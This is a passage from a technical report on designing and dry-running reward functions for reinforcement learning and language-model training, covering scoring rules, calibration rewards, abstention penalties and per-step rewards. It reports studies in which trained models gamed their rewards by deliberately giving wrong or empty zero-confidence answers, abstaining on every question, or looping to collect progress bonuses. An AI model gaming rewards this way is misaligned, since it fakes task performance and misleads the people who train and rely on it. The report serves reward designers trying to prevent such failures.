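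Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AudioRSI*, raise the same objection to final-answer rewards for models that answer four-option questions about sound recordings. The problem extends beyond pure guesses. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that 18.2% of the steps in model solutions with a correct final answer were wrong, yet a single reward for the whole solution would still encourage them. In solutions with a wrong final answer, about half the steps were right, and the same reward would penalize them.

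Averaging over many episodes takes the least work, and a proper scoring rule already relies on it. Suppose a group of eight attempts at one fault contains four uniform hedges and four blind guesses, one of them lucky. Each hedge scores 0, the lucky guess scores 1 and each unlucky guess scores −1.67, so the average is −0.5. The lucky guess gets the largest advantage, +1.5, but the three unlucky guesses get −1.17 each. The advantages therefore add up to −2 for guessing and +2 for hedging. Training should move the policy towards hedging, provided the algorithm doesn't distort the scores.

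An average over only a few faults is noisy. In a dry run with three faults, the blind guesser has a 16% chance of outscoring the hedger. For the four-cause task, the designer can avoid sampling by taking one fault, submitting full confidence on each of the four causes in turn, and averaging the four scores. This gives exactly −1 after four function calls.

Another remedy is to make the agent report how sure it is, which is why the four-cause task asks for probabilities. An honest agent without evidence submits 0.25 for each cause, so it makes no guess that could be rewarded for being lucky. This works only as far as training teaches the agent to be honest, because a single overconfident guess that happens to be right still earns full marks. Reporting confidence also takes extra text. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a model trained to discuss and state its confidence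 wrote 249 tokens per answer on a question-answering task, compared with 92 for a model trained only to be right.

The remaining remedy is to reward gathering evidence. If opening the log that reveals the fault adds 0.2, an oracle that reads the log gets 1.2 and the lucky guess gets 1. But a hedger that opens the log, ignores it and submits 0.25 for each cause now gets 0.2. Declining to choose then earns a positive reward, so the designer has to script this agent too.

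Rewards for good reasoning have the same weakness on a larger scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, describes them as harder to collect than rewards for final answers and easier to hack if badly specified. Fan and colleagues object that hand-made versions contain several terms that someone has to tune against each other. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) adds a reward for meeting a list of criteria. Accuracy rose until the weight on that reward reached 0.5, then fell as the model focused more on the criteria and less on the answer.

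The gains can be modest even when the extra credit works. Fan and colleagues let the model compare its own attempts and added the result to the reward for correct answers. Accuracy on one test of audio understanding was 76.1%, compared with 74.6% for an existing system with the same base model and data but a different reward.

### Where the hedger belongs

One natural plan is to give the oracle a high score, the hedger a medium score, the blind guesser a score near zero, and the confidently wrong agent a negative score. Another is to give the hedger zero and every worse agent a negative score. Either plan can use a proper scoring rule, because adding a constant to the rule or multiplying it by a positive number leaves it proper. The choice matters when the agent can also do something the rule doesn't score, such as not answering.

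Compare the rescaled Brier score with 1 − B/2, which has the same B but never goes below zero:

| Agent | 1 − B/0.75 | 1 − B/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform hedger | 0 | 0.625 |
| Blind guesser | −1 | 0.25 |
| Fully confident wrong agent | −1.67 | 0 |

Both columns rank submissions the same way, but they treat a missing answer differently if the reward code carelessly defaults to 0 when it finds no valid answer. Under 1 − B/2, a score of 0 matches full confidence in a false cause, and every other submission scores higher. Under 1 − B/0.75, it matches the hedger's score and is a full point above the blind guesser's. Under the second formula, an overconfident model with a negative average early in training could therefore raise its reward by breaking the format.

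The designer can keep the hedger at zero and still prevent this by scoring a missing answer at −1.67 in the first column, which is equivalent to zero in the second. The designer needs to decide the gap between the scores for the hedger and for no answer, which the words "medium" and "zero" don't specify.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to forecast yes-or-no events for a reward of minus the squared error, so a forecast of 50% always earns −0.25. A missing or unreadable forecast earned −1 in training, the same as a forecast that was certain and wrong, but −0.25 in evaluation, the same as a 50% forecast. The training score gives the model a strong reason to answer, and the evaluation score keeps formatting mistakes from dominating a comparison of forecasting skill. A dry run with the evaluation code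 would therefore have shown the wrong training reward for an agent that gives no readable forecast.

Some designers make hedging a separate action with a fixed medium score. Damani and colleagues tested a version that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know". Under this reward, an agent should abstain whether it is 40% or 10% sure of its answer, so it doesn't train a model to distinguish the two. The trained model was as accurate as the one they trained with a proper scoring rule, but its confidence was much less reliable. They also suspect that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions stops attempting them and so stops improving.

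A score of zero may also be too low for the hedger when the evidence really is missing. Gan and colleagues include questions that can't be answered from the supplied text, and they train the model towards a uniform distribution on those questions. When they measure accuracy on such a question with four options, they count the model as correct if its highest probability is below 0.625. If the four-cause task included faults with no usable logs, the designer could adopt the same convention. On those faults, the oracle would also submit 0.25 for each cause and should tie with the hedger.

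An alternative is to add a "none of these" option with its own probability, which suits cases where the true answer may not be on the list. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) allows this option in every multiple-choice question its system answers. The oracle then has to be able to choose it, and the hedger has to spread its probability over five options instead of four.

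### One answer and a stated confidence

Many tasks have no short list of options. An agent that has to write a number or a name can't give a probability to every possible answer, but it can give one answer and state how likely it is to be right. Damani and colleagues built a reward for this format, which they call RLCR. With q for the stated confidence, the reward is

```
correct − (q − correct)²        where correct is 1 or 0
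```

The next table gives the scores for five submissions, with and without the leading correctness term. The lucky and unlucky guesses come from an agent that picks one of four causes at random and honestly states 25% confidence. The knowingly wrong agent gives an answer it knows is false and states zero confidence.

| Submission | Correct minus squared error | Minus squared error only |
|---|---|---|
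| Oracle, confidence 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lucky guess, confidence 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.56 |
| Unlucky guess, confidence 0.25 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Knowingly wrong, confidence 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidently wrong, confidence 1 | −1 | −1 |

Under the full reward, a lucky guess scores less than a correct answer the agent knew, as long as the guesser admits to guessing. A guesser that claims certainty scores 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, which averages to −0.5. The honest guesser averages 0.06.

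Damani and colleagues prove that the reward encourages both honesty and accuracy. If an answer has probability p of being right, the agent minimizes its expected squared error by stating q = p, which makes that error p(1 − p). An honest agent's expected reward is therefore p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the agent also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also derives the formula from a quiz in which a right answer earns 1, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected reward for answering is positive only when the chance of being right is above t. The paper scales the rewards so that the penalty stays bounded, then averages them over all values of t from 0 to 1. Stating a confidence of 0.6 is then equivalent to answering every quiz with t below 0.6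 and skipping the rest. Because of the averaging, a designer who doesn't know how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be doesn't have to pick a single value.

The training results roughly matched the proof. Damani and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter language model and trained it on questions, some of which were missing paragraphs needed for the answer. On a test with all the needed paragraphs present, the model trained with RLCR was right 62.1% of the time, against 63.0% for a model trained on correctness alone. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 for the RLCR model and 0.37 for the other model, which almost always stated a confidence above 0.9.

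Without the correctness term, the knowingly wrong agent ties with the oracle at 0, the highest score available. It also beats every agent that is honestly unsure, since the squared error always lowers their scores. Damani and colleagues used this reward to train a model that had already learned to answer 63% of the questions. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it was perfectly calibrated because it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

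A designer who had scripted only the four core archetypes would have had little warning of the fault, because their scores fall in the expected order. The oracle scores highest, the confidently wrong agent lowest, and the guesser in between. The fault shows up when the designer tests the knowingly wrong agent, so that agent belongs in every dry run of a reward that scores confidence.

### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

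A reward that includes a correctness term can still favor wrong answers if the confidence term can outweigh it. Damani and colleagues show this with a reward that gives 1 for a correct answer plus the logarithmic score of the stated confidence. An honest agent that is 25% sure expects −0.31 under this reward, but it would get 0 by stating a confidence of 0 in an answer that is certain to be wrong.

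The effect also appeared in a toy task, where the model saw up to five draws from a set of five options, each with its own hidden probability, and had to predict the next draw. It could also reply −1, an invalid option, with a confidence of 0. When the reward used squared error, the model reached 34.4% accuracy. When the reward used the logarithm, it replied −1 almost every time and scored 0%. On the ordinary question-answering task, the model trained with the logarithm still got 59.5% right and showed no sign of giving invalid answers.

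Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out when such a reward invites deliberate errors, which they call confidence reward hacking. They write f(c) for the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) for a wrong one. They want the pair to have three properties: f should rise with confidence and g should fall, honesty should give the best expected reward, and an honest agent should expect more reward when it is more likely to be right. The last property fails when the reward favors deliberate errors.

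To check that an honest agent's expected reward under a proper rule never falls as its chance of being right rises, the designer only has to score a right answer and a wrong answer, both with a confidence of 0, and confirm that the right one earns at least as much. This works because the expected reward grows with the chance of being right at a rate of f − g, where f and g are the rewards for right and wrong answers at that level of confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, the difference is smallest at 0. If f is at least as large as g there, it is at least as large everywhere.

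RLCR only just passes, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the designer doubles the squared error, perhaps to discourage overconfidence more strongly, the right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and the wrong one still earns 0. An agent that honestly states 25% now gets −0.125 whether its answer is right or wrong, but it can get 0 by replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues calculate that with the doubled error, any agent whose chance of being right is below 1/2 scores higher by failing deliberately. With the logarithm in place of the squared error, the threshold is about 0.65, so even the honest agent with a 60% hint would score higher by failing on purpose.

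They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on several rewards. The table gives its accuracy on questions with some of the source texts removed, sorted by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correct minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correct minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correct plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
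| Minus squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Because of the doubled error, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory that an agent gives up first where it is least likely to succeed. A team that watched only the average reward during training would not have noticed the problem, because giving up on hard questions raises that average.

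The same reward had different effects on other data. On one set of mathematics problems, the doubled error did almost no harm, even on hard problems that the model solved only 32% of the time. On a more difficult set, accuracy fell from between 39% and 53% to almost zero at every level of difficulty. The calculation identifies an incentive, but whether a model finds and follows it depends on the data and the run. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when this happens to future work. The check takes only two function calls, so a designer has little reason to skip it.

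Passing the check does not make a reward good. Correctness alone passes because it ignores confidence, but it produced the most overconfident models in the comparison. Another reward, which gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, passed every condition in the strict sense. But on the difficult mathematics problems, it lowered accuracy on the easy group to 33%, compared with 53% for correctness alone.

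## Checking the order of scores and the size of the gaps

The designer compares the archetypes' scores with the ranking they wrote down, and also needs to check the gaps between the scores. A reward can rank every agent as intended and still encourage reckless behaviour, because the gaps determine how much risk is worth taking. A study of self-driving cars offers a simple test for the order and another for the gaps.

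### A crash and a parked car

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving. They examined the reward functions of ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its task, so they had to write to the researchers behind the other nine.

Knox and colleagues' preference test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. People would agree that staying parked is better, so the parked car should have the higher return. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. They didn't calculate returns for the nine publications outside the group they studied in detail, but after reading those reward functions they expected a similar proportion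 to fail.

It's easy to write such a reward by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every 100 metres and loses 20 points for a collision. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway earns 50 points and loses 20, so it finishes with 30, while the parked car gets 0.

Researchers may have missed the problem because of how they usually design these rewards. For eight of the publications, the researchers described their process to Knox and colleagues, and in every case they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. Someone who works this way looks at what trained cars do and has no particular reason to score a parked one.

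A failed comparison proves that the reward has a flaw but doesn't measure how serious the flaw is. Knox and colleagues therefore chose a pair in which people strongly prefer one option. The honest agent with a 60% hint and the uniform hedger form a similar pair in the four-cause task. An engineer would much rather have the hint, but the lenient rule from the start of this report gives the honest agent 0.6 and the hedger 1.

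### How much risk pays

Suppose the designer of the driving reward raises the collision penalty from 20 to 100. The crash now returns −50, the parked car 0 and a completed trip 100, so the order is right. But a real car crashes on only some trips, so the designer also needs to know how often it can crash before staying parked would score better.

Knox and colleagues answer this with an indifference test, which they take from utility theory. Let B be a certain outcome, such as staying parked. The alternative is a gamble that ends in the good outcome C with probability p and in the bad outcome A otherwise. The gamble and the certain outcome are worth the same when

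```
G(B) = p G(C) + (1 − p) G(A)

so   p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A))
```

where G is the return. With the new penalty, p is (0 + 50)/(100 + 50), or one third. A car that completes only 40% of its trips and crashes on the rest would therefore outscore the parked car.

To make p easier to judge, Knox and colleagues convert it into the distance driven per crash. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) completed trips for every crash, and the crashed trip adds half a trip. In the example, this gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 trip per crash, or one crash every 10 kilometres. If the designer wanted at least 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be 1,000,000 points, enough to cancel all the progress points the car earns over that distance.

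To estimate how often drunk teenagers crash, Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of how much more often drunk drivers crash. All nine reward functions allowed more frequent crashes than this. Even under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager and still score as well as a parked car. The human figure is rough, but only an enormous error in it would change the conclusion. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, and they say it shouldn't have to meet the standards of real roads.

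The two rewards that passed the preference test failed this one. A designer who checked only how they ranked a crash, a parked car and a completed trip would have approved both.

### Break-even confidence

The same calculation works for any task in which an agent can answer or decline to. Suppose the agent in the four-cause task names one cause or says "I don't know". It gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. Abstaining is the certain outcome and answering is the gamble. If the answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − c(1 − p). This is zero when

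```
p = c / (1 + c)
```

This value of p is the break-even confidence. An agent should answer when its confidence is higher than this and abstain when it is lower. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give break-even confidences of 50%, 75% and 90%.

The table shows the average reward for five agents under four penalties. Apart from the one that always abstains, all of them always answer.

| Agent | Chance of being right | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 9 |
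|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent that follows a 60% hint | 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| Always abstains | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blind guesser | 25% | 0.25 | −0.5 | −2 | −6.5 |
| Confidently wrong agent | 0% | 0 | −1 | −3 | −9 |

With no penalty, the blind guesser outscores the agent that abstains. Once the penalty c exceeds 1/3, the guesser scores lower, because its 25% chance of being right is below the break-even confidence. The agent with the hint should answer when c is 1 and abstain when c is 3 or 9.

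The designer can choose c by comparing the time a wrong diagnosis wastes with the time a correct one saves. If a correct diagnosis saves an engineer one hour compared with no diagnosis, and a wrong one wastes three, c should be 3. If the engineers would rather set the minimum confidence the agent needs before it names a cause, a confidence of t gives c = t/(1 − t), so 80% means a penalty of 4.

The real reward code may have a different break-even confidence from the one the designer intended, because other terms affect the scores. The designer can measure it by scoring a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention:

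```
break_even = (abstain − wrong) / (right − wrong)
```

For example, the code might add a formatting bonus of 0.2 to any reply in which the parser finds a cause. With c = 3, a right answer then scores 1.2 and a wrong one −2.8, while an abstention still scores 0 because it names no cause. The break-even confidence falls from 75% to 70%. A larger bonus would lower it further, and someone reading only the penalty in the code would not see the change.

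### Telling the model the threshold

Tests that give 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else reward a model for guessing whenever it is unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three co-authors, suggests penalizing wrong answers and stating the confidence threshold in the question, so that the model can guess only when its confidence is high enough. The paper gives 50%, 75% and 90% as natural thresholds, but prints the penalty for 75% as 2. The correct penalty is 3, since with a penalty of 2, guessing raises the expected score at any confidence above 67%.

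Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use the correct penalties in the later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They also show that giving 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentives without negative scores. They gave four frontier models 4,326 factual questions with the scoring rule attached, and the models abstained more as the threshold t rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a script that always abstains would have scored higher.

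In other tests, models barely responded to the penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, asked 11 frontier models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with a stated penalty of 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, although more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, got similar results with penalties from 0.1 to 100.

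Wang and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were, then applied the break-even rule to the stated confidence themselves. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the score of every model they tested. GPT-5-nano, for example, went from −0.69 to almost zero on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models did not use when deciding whether to answer. But most of the models were far too confident, so even with the rule every model scored below zero, which is worse than always abstaining.

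The wording of the prompt may partly explain why the studies disagree. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with the rule that Kalai and colleagues had used. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain, not to the threshold. Without the line, some models also declined questions at one threshold and answered them at a stricter one, on 40% of the questions in the worst case. An agent with fixed beliefs could never do this if it followed the rule.

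A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model follows the threshold. To test a reward meant to teach a model to follow a stated threshold, the designer should script one agent that follows it and others that ignore it. Suppose all of them have the 60% hint, and the threshold is 50%, 75% or 90% equally often. The agent that follows the threshold answers only at 50% and averages 0.07. An agent that always answers averages −1.13, and one that always abstains gets 0. The order is right, but the agent that follows the threshold beats the one that always abstains by only 0.07. This reward strongly discourages careless answering but only weakly encourages the model to tell the thresholds apart.

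The training algorithm can weaken the incentive further. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) examines why an earlier effort to train a model on many thresholds failed. That effort used GRPO, which in its usual form also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose four of eight attempts are right and four are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the average reward is 0 and each reward is 1 point above or below it. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4 and each reward is 5 points above or below it. After the division, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty no longer affects them.

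He and colleagues show that this happens in every group with only two different rewards. The penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare and became rarer during training. When they removed the division and made other changes to keep training stable, a 4-billion-parameter model did learn to respond to the penalty. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still 9 points short of the highest target. A dry run can't detect this problem, so a designer who relies on the size of a penalty should check separately whether the trainer's division cancels it.

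### When a heavy penalty stops the agent from trying

Designers have a practical reason to keep penalties small. Early in training, a policy is usually bad at its task. If the penalties for mistakes are very large, the policy may correctly learn that doing nothing earns more reward than trying, and it then gets no practice. A car, for example, would stay parked. On this view, a small penalty for crashes is a sensible way to let the car gain experience.

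Knox and colleagues acknowledge the danger but reject the lenient reward. They argue that the reward function defines the task, and that the right trade-off between progress and crashes doesn't depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives well enough to make trying worthwhile. Alternatively, the designer can start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. The small penalty helps the policy learn early on, but the final policy still has to do well under the true reward.

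Mohamadi and colleagues provide some evidence on how serious the danger is. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and various penalties for a wrong answer. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the model gave wrong answers less than 2% of the time and abstained mostly on hard puzzles. With a penalty of 10, it was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but this had fallen to 10% by step 300 without any change to the penalty. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

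The objection was right for the heaviest penalty, but a designer watching the run with a penalty of 10 might have stopped it too early. The break-even confidence was 91% with the penalty of 10 and 95% with the heaviest penalty, which seems a small gap for such different outcomes. These results come from one small model on one kind of puzzle, so the point at which training collapses will probably differ for other models and tasks.

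The break-even formula can help set a temporary penalty. Answering has a positive expected reward as long as the penalty c is below p/(1 − p), where p is the policy's current chance of being right. If the untrained model diagnoses 40% of faults correctly, this limit is 0.67, so the designer could start with a penalty of 0.5. The limit rises to 1.5 at 60% accuracy and 3 at 75%. These accuracies are averages, and the model will be surer about some faults than others, so the penalty can rise somewhat faster once the model has learned which faults it is likely to diagnose correctly.

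If the penalty changes during training, the designer has several reward functions to test. The final one matters most because it expresses what they want. If they stop training early, the model will have learned from a more lenient reward than the one they approved.

Making all the rewards smaller doesn't solve the problem. In one of their changes, He and colleagues multiplied the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same factor, which shrinks as the target rises. For a target of 90%, this can turn rewards of 1 and −9 into 0.1 and −0.9. The scaling keeps a few heavily penalized mistakes from dominating training, but the break-even confidence stays at 90%, so a policy that is right 40% of the time still does better by abstaining.

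### Turning many comparisons into one number

With six archetypes there are 15 pairs to compare, and with 20 there are 190. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, summarize such comparisons in one number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some behaviours, the reward function ranks the same ones by their returns, and the coefficient measures how well the rankings agree. It is an existing statistic, Kendall's tau-b, applied to rewards:

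```
coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P = pairs that both rankings put in the same order
Q = pairs that they put in opposite orders
X = pairs tied only under the reward
Y = pairs tied only in the person's ranking
```

It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The person doesn't have to rank every pair.

The four-cause task has five agents, with an intended ranking from the oracle down to the confidently wrong agent, which gives ten pairs. The rule that honesty should score higher than exaggeration adds an eleventh. The table shows the coefficient for four of the reward formulas from earlier sections.

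| Reward | Same order | Opposite order | Tied by the reward | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rule (1 if the true cause got at least 0.2) | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.70 |
| Linear score | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Top-answer accuracy | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Rescaled Brier score | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The coefficient correctly ranks the Brier score highest. But it also gives a respectable 0.70 to a rule that awards full marks to an agent with no knowledge. Because the coefficient counts every pair equally, eight easy comparisons outweigh the error that would ruin training. Adding more easy archetypes would raise the coefficient without improving the reward. A designer should therefore treat any reversed pair as a failure and use the coefficient mainly to compare drafts.

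Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners compared pairs of reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. They could see a ranking of 12 recorded episodes that supposedly came from an expert. They picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficients and 93% of the time with them, and they found the work less demanding with them. The test somewhat favours the coefficient, because the "expert" ranking came from the same performance measure used to judge the trained agents. Real experts are less consistent, and collecting their rankings takes time.

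The sequel, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), reports a study of a harder task, in which another 11 practitioners set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. After each change, all of them saw the returns for 15 pairs of recorded landings and which landing in each pair an expert preferred. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six practitioners' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five.

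The people without the coefficient could have counted the wrongly ordered pairs themselves, so even a simple summary may be worth showing. But with five people in one group and six in the other, one or two skilled participants could have produced much of the difference. The coefficient also didn't save much work, since people who saw it changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't.

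Because of this effort, the sequel also trains reward models to maximize a smooth version of the coefficient. The original coefficient counts each pair fully, however small the difference in returns, while the smooth version gives a pair more weight as the difference grows, up to a limit. Reward models trained this way did at least as well as models trained with the standard method on three simulated control tasks.

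CARD, an earlier system described in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), uses how episodes rank by reward to decide whether to start training. A language model writes reward code for a robot task, and CARD trains a robot on the first draft and saves the episodes. It then scores these episodes with each new draft and checks whether the successful ones get higher rewards than the failures. If too few do, CARD skips training and sends the draft back to the language model with examples of what went wrong.

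CARD compares the average reward per step, because successful episodes often end early and a long failure can collect more reward in total. But this check can pass a reward function that favors failure during training. Suppose a success takes 20 steps and earns 1 point per step, while a failure lasts 100 steps and earns 0.5 per step. The draft passes because the success has the higher average. But training maximizes total reward, and the failure collects 50 points while the success collects only 20. Averaging hides this effect of episode length from the designer, so a dry run should compare the returns that training will use.

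### What a perfect ranking can hide

Even a coefficient of 1 gives little information about how strongly a reward favors risk. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate their measure with a driving reward that gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These three outcomes are in the right order, so the coefficient is 1. Muslimani and colleagues then add a car that succeeds on 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest. Its average return is 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, while most people would rather leave the car parked. The other five pairs are in the right order, so the coefficient falls to 0.67.

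If the designer changes the crash reward to −100, the unreliable car averages −1 and falls below the parked one. All six pairs are then in the right order and the coefficient is 1. But the indifference test gives p = 100/110, so a car that crashes on one trip in twelve would still outscore a parked one. The coefficient doesn't reflect this because the scripted agents don't include such a car.

The same thing happens with the penalty for a wrong diagnosis. The intended order, from best to worst, is the oracle, the agent that always abstains, the blind guesser and the confidently wrong agent. Every penalty above 1/3 produces this order and a coefficient of 1. With a penalty of 0.5, answering is worthwhile at 34% confidence, but with a penalty of 9, it is worthwhile only above 90%. Models trained on these two rewards should behave very differently, even though the coefficient is 1 for both.

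A ranking can narrow down the break-even confidence if it includes agents whose accuracy is close to the intended value. For a threshold of 75%, the designer can script two agents that always answer, one with a hint that is right 70% of the time and the other with a hint that is right 80% of the time. The intended ranking puts the 80% agent above the agent that abstains and the 70% agent below it. The reward function produces this ranking only if c is between 2.33 and 4.

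## Tasks with many steps and rewards given by a model

In most examples so far, an agent's score has depended on one final submission. When a reward function gives reward at every step, an agent can also raise its total by repeating itself, lingering or leaving early. When code can't check the answer, a language model often scores it, which introduces other weaknesses. Testing each of these kinds of reward requires extra archetypes.

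### Five agents that avoid the work

Suppose the agent in the four-cause task also has to repair the web service. The repair takes ten actions, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if the service works. The episode ends when the service works, when the agent closes the incident, or after 100 steps. None of the agents below repairs anything, so none of them should score well.

| Agent | What it does | Fault it can expose |
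|---|---|---|
| Idle agent | Issues no commands | An untouched system counts as a success |
| Repeater | Restarts the service at every step | One action pays whatever the situation |
| Looper | Applies a fix, undoes it and applies it again | The same progress pays more than once |
| Quitter | Closes the incident on the first step | Leaving early avoids the costs of trying |
| Staller | Rereads logs until the time limit | Staying in the episode pays more than finishing |

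If the list of actions is short, the designer can run one repeater for each. A tutorial for Grid2Op (2020), a simulator of electricity grids, describes a reward with a flaw that such a script would reveal. The reward measures the spare capacity on each power line, and all of a disconnected line's capacity counts as spare. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to disconnect every line, which leaves everybody without power. Grid2Op prevents this with "game over" conditions that end the episode in failure.

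### Why a constant reward per step changes the winner

Designers often add a small constant to the reward at every step. A positive constant can encourage a walking robot to stay upright, and a negative one can encourage an agent to hurry. Adding a constant once per episode doesn't change the ranking of the scripted agents. A constant added at every step accumulates, so it favours longer episodes if it is positive and shorter ones if it is negative.

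The next table shows this for the repair task. The honest agent works for 40 steps and succeeds half the time.

| Agent | Steps | No constant | +0.02 per step | −0.02 per step | −0.2 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 10 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Honest agent | 40 | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.3 | −7.5 |
| Quitter | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.2 |
| Staller | 100 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −20 |

With a constant c, the oracle gets 1 + 10c, the staller 100c and the quitter c. The staller outscores the oracle when c is above 1/90, or about 0.011, and the quitter outscores it when c is below −1/9, or about −0.11. Between these values the oracle scores highest, but a model early in training is much more like the honest agent than the oracle. At c = −0.02 the honest agent scores below the quitter, so the model may learn to close every incident immediately.

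The constant has this effect because an agent gets no reward after the episode ends, so it compares every further step with zero. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) uses this to explain why agents prolong the episode when rewards are always positive and end it when they are always negative. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes two tasks that test for this effect. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. The reward for every step is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards stopping early does badly on the first and well on the second. The constant does no harm if all episodes have the same length.

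A constant reward for each step can also help a policy learn. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for each step that a simulated walker stayed on its feet, then tested the trained walkers without the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With no bonus, the algorithm had trouble finding a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward. A dry run with scripted agents can rule out any bonus at which the stalling agent scores highest, but it can't find the best bonus.

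### Progress that pays more than once

Suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of 0.1 for each step towards the goal, to guide it through the repair, with no penalty for stepping back. The looper completes the first repair action, undoes it and starts again. In 100 steps it completes that action 50 times and earns 5.0. An agent that finishes the repair earns 2.0, which is 1 for finishing plus ten progress bonuses of 0.1.

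The highest-scoring agent here loops for 90 steps before it repairs the service. It receives 4.5 for the loop and 2.0 for the repair, a total of 6.5. A team that checked only whether the trained model repaired the service would find nothing wrong except that it was slow.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an early case of this fault. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not punishing it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on reward shaping. Slides from a course at Brown University (2024) give a similar example from robot soccer, where an agent given a bonus for getting the ball touches it repeatedly and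 never tries to score.

### Potential-based shaping

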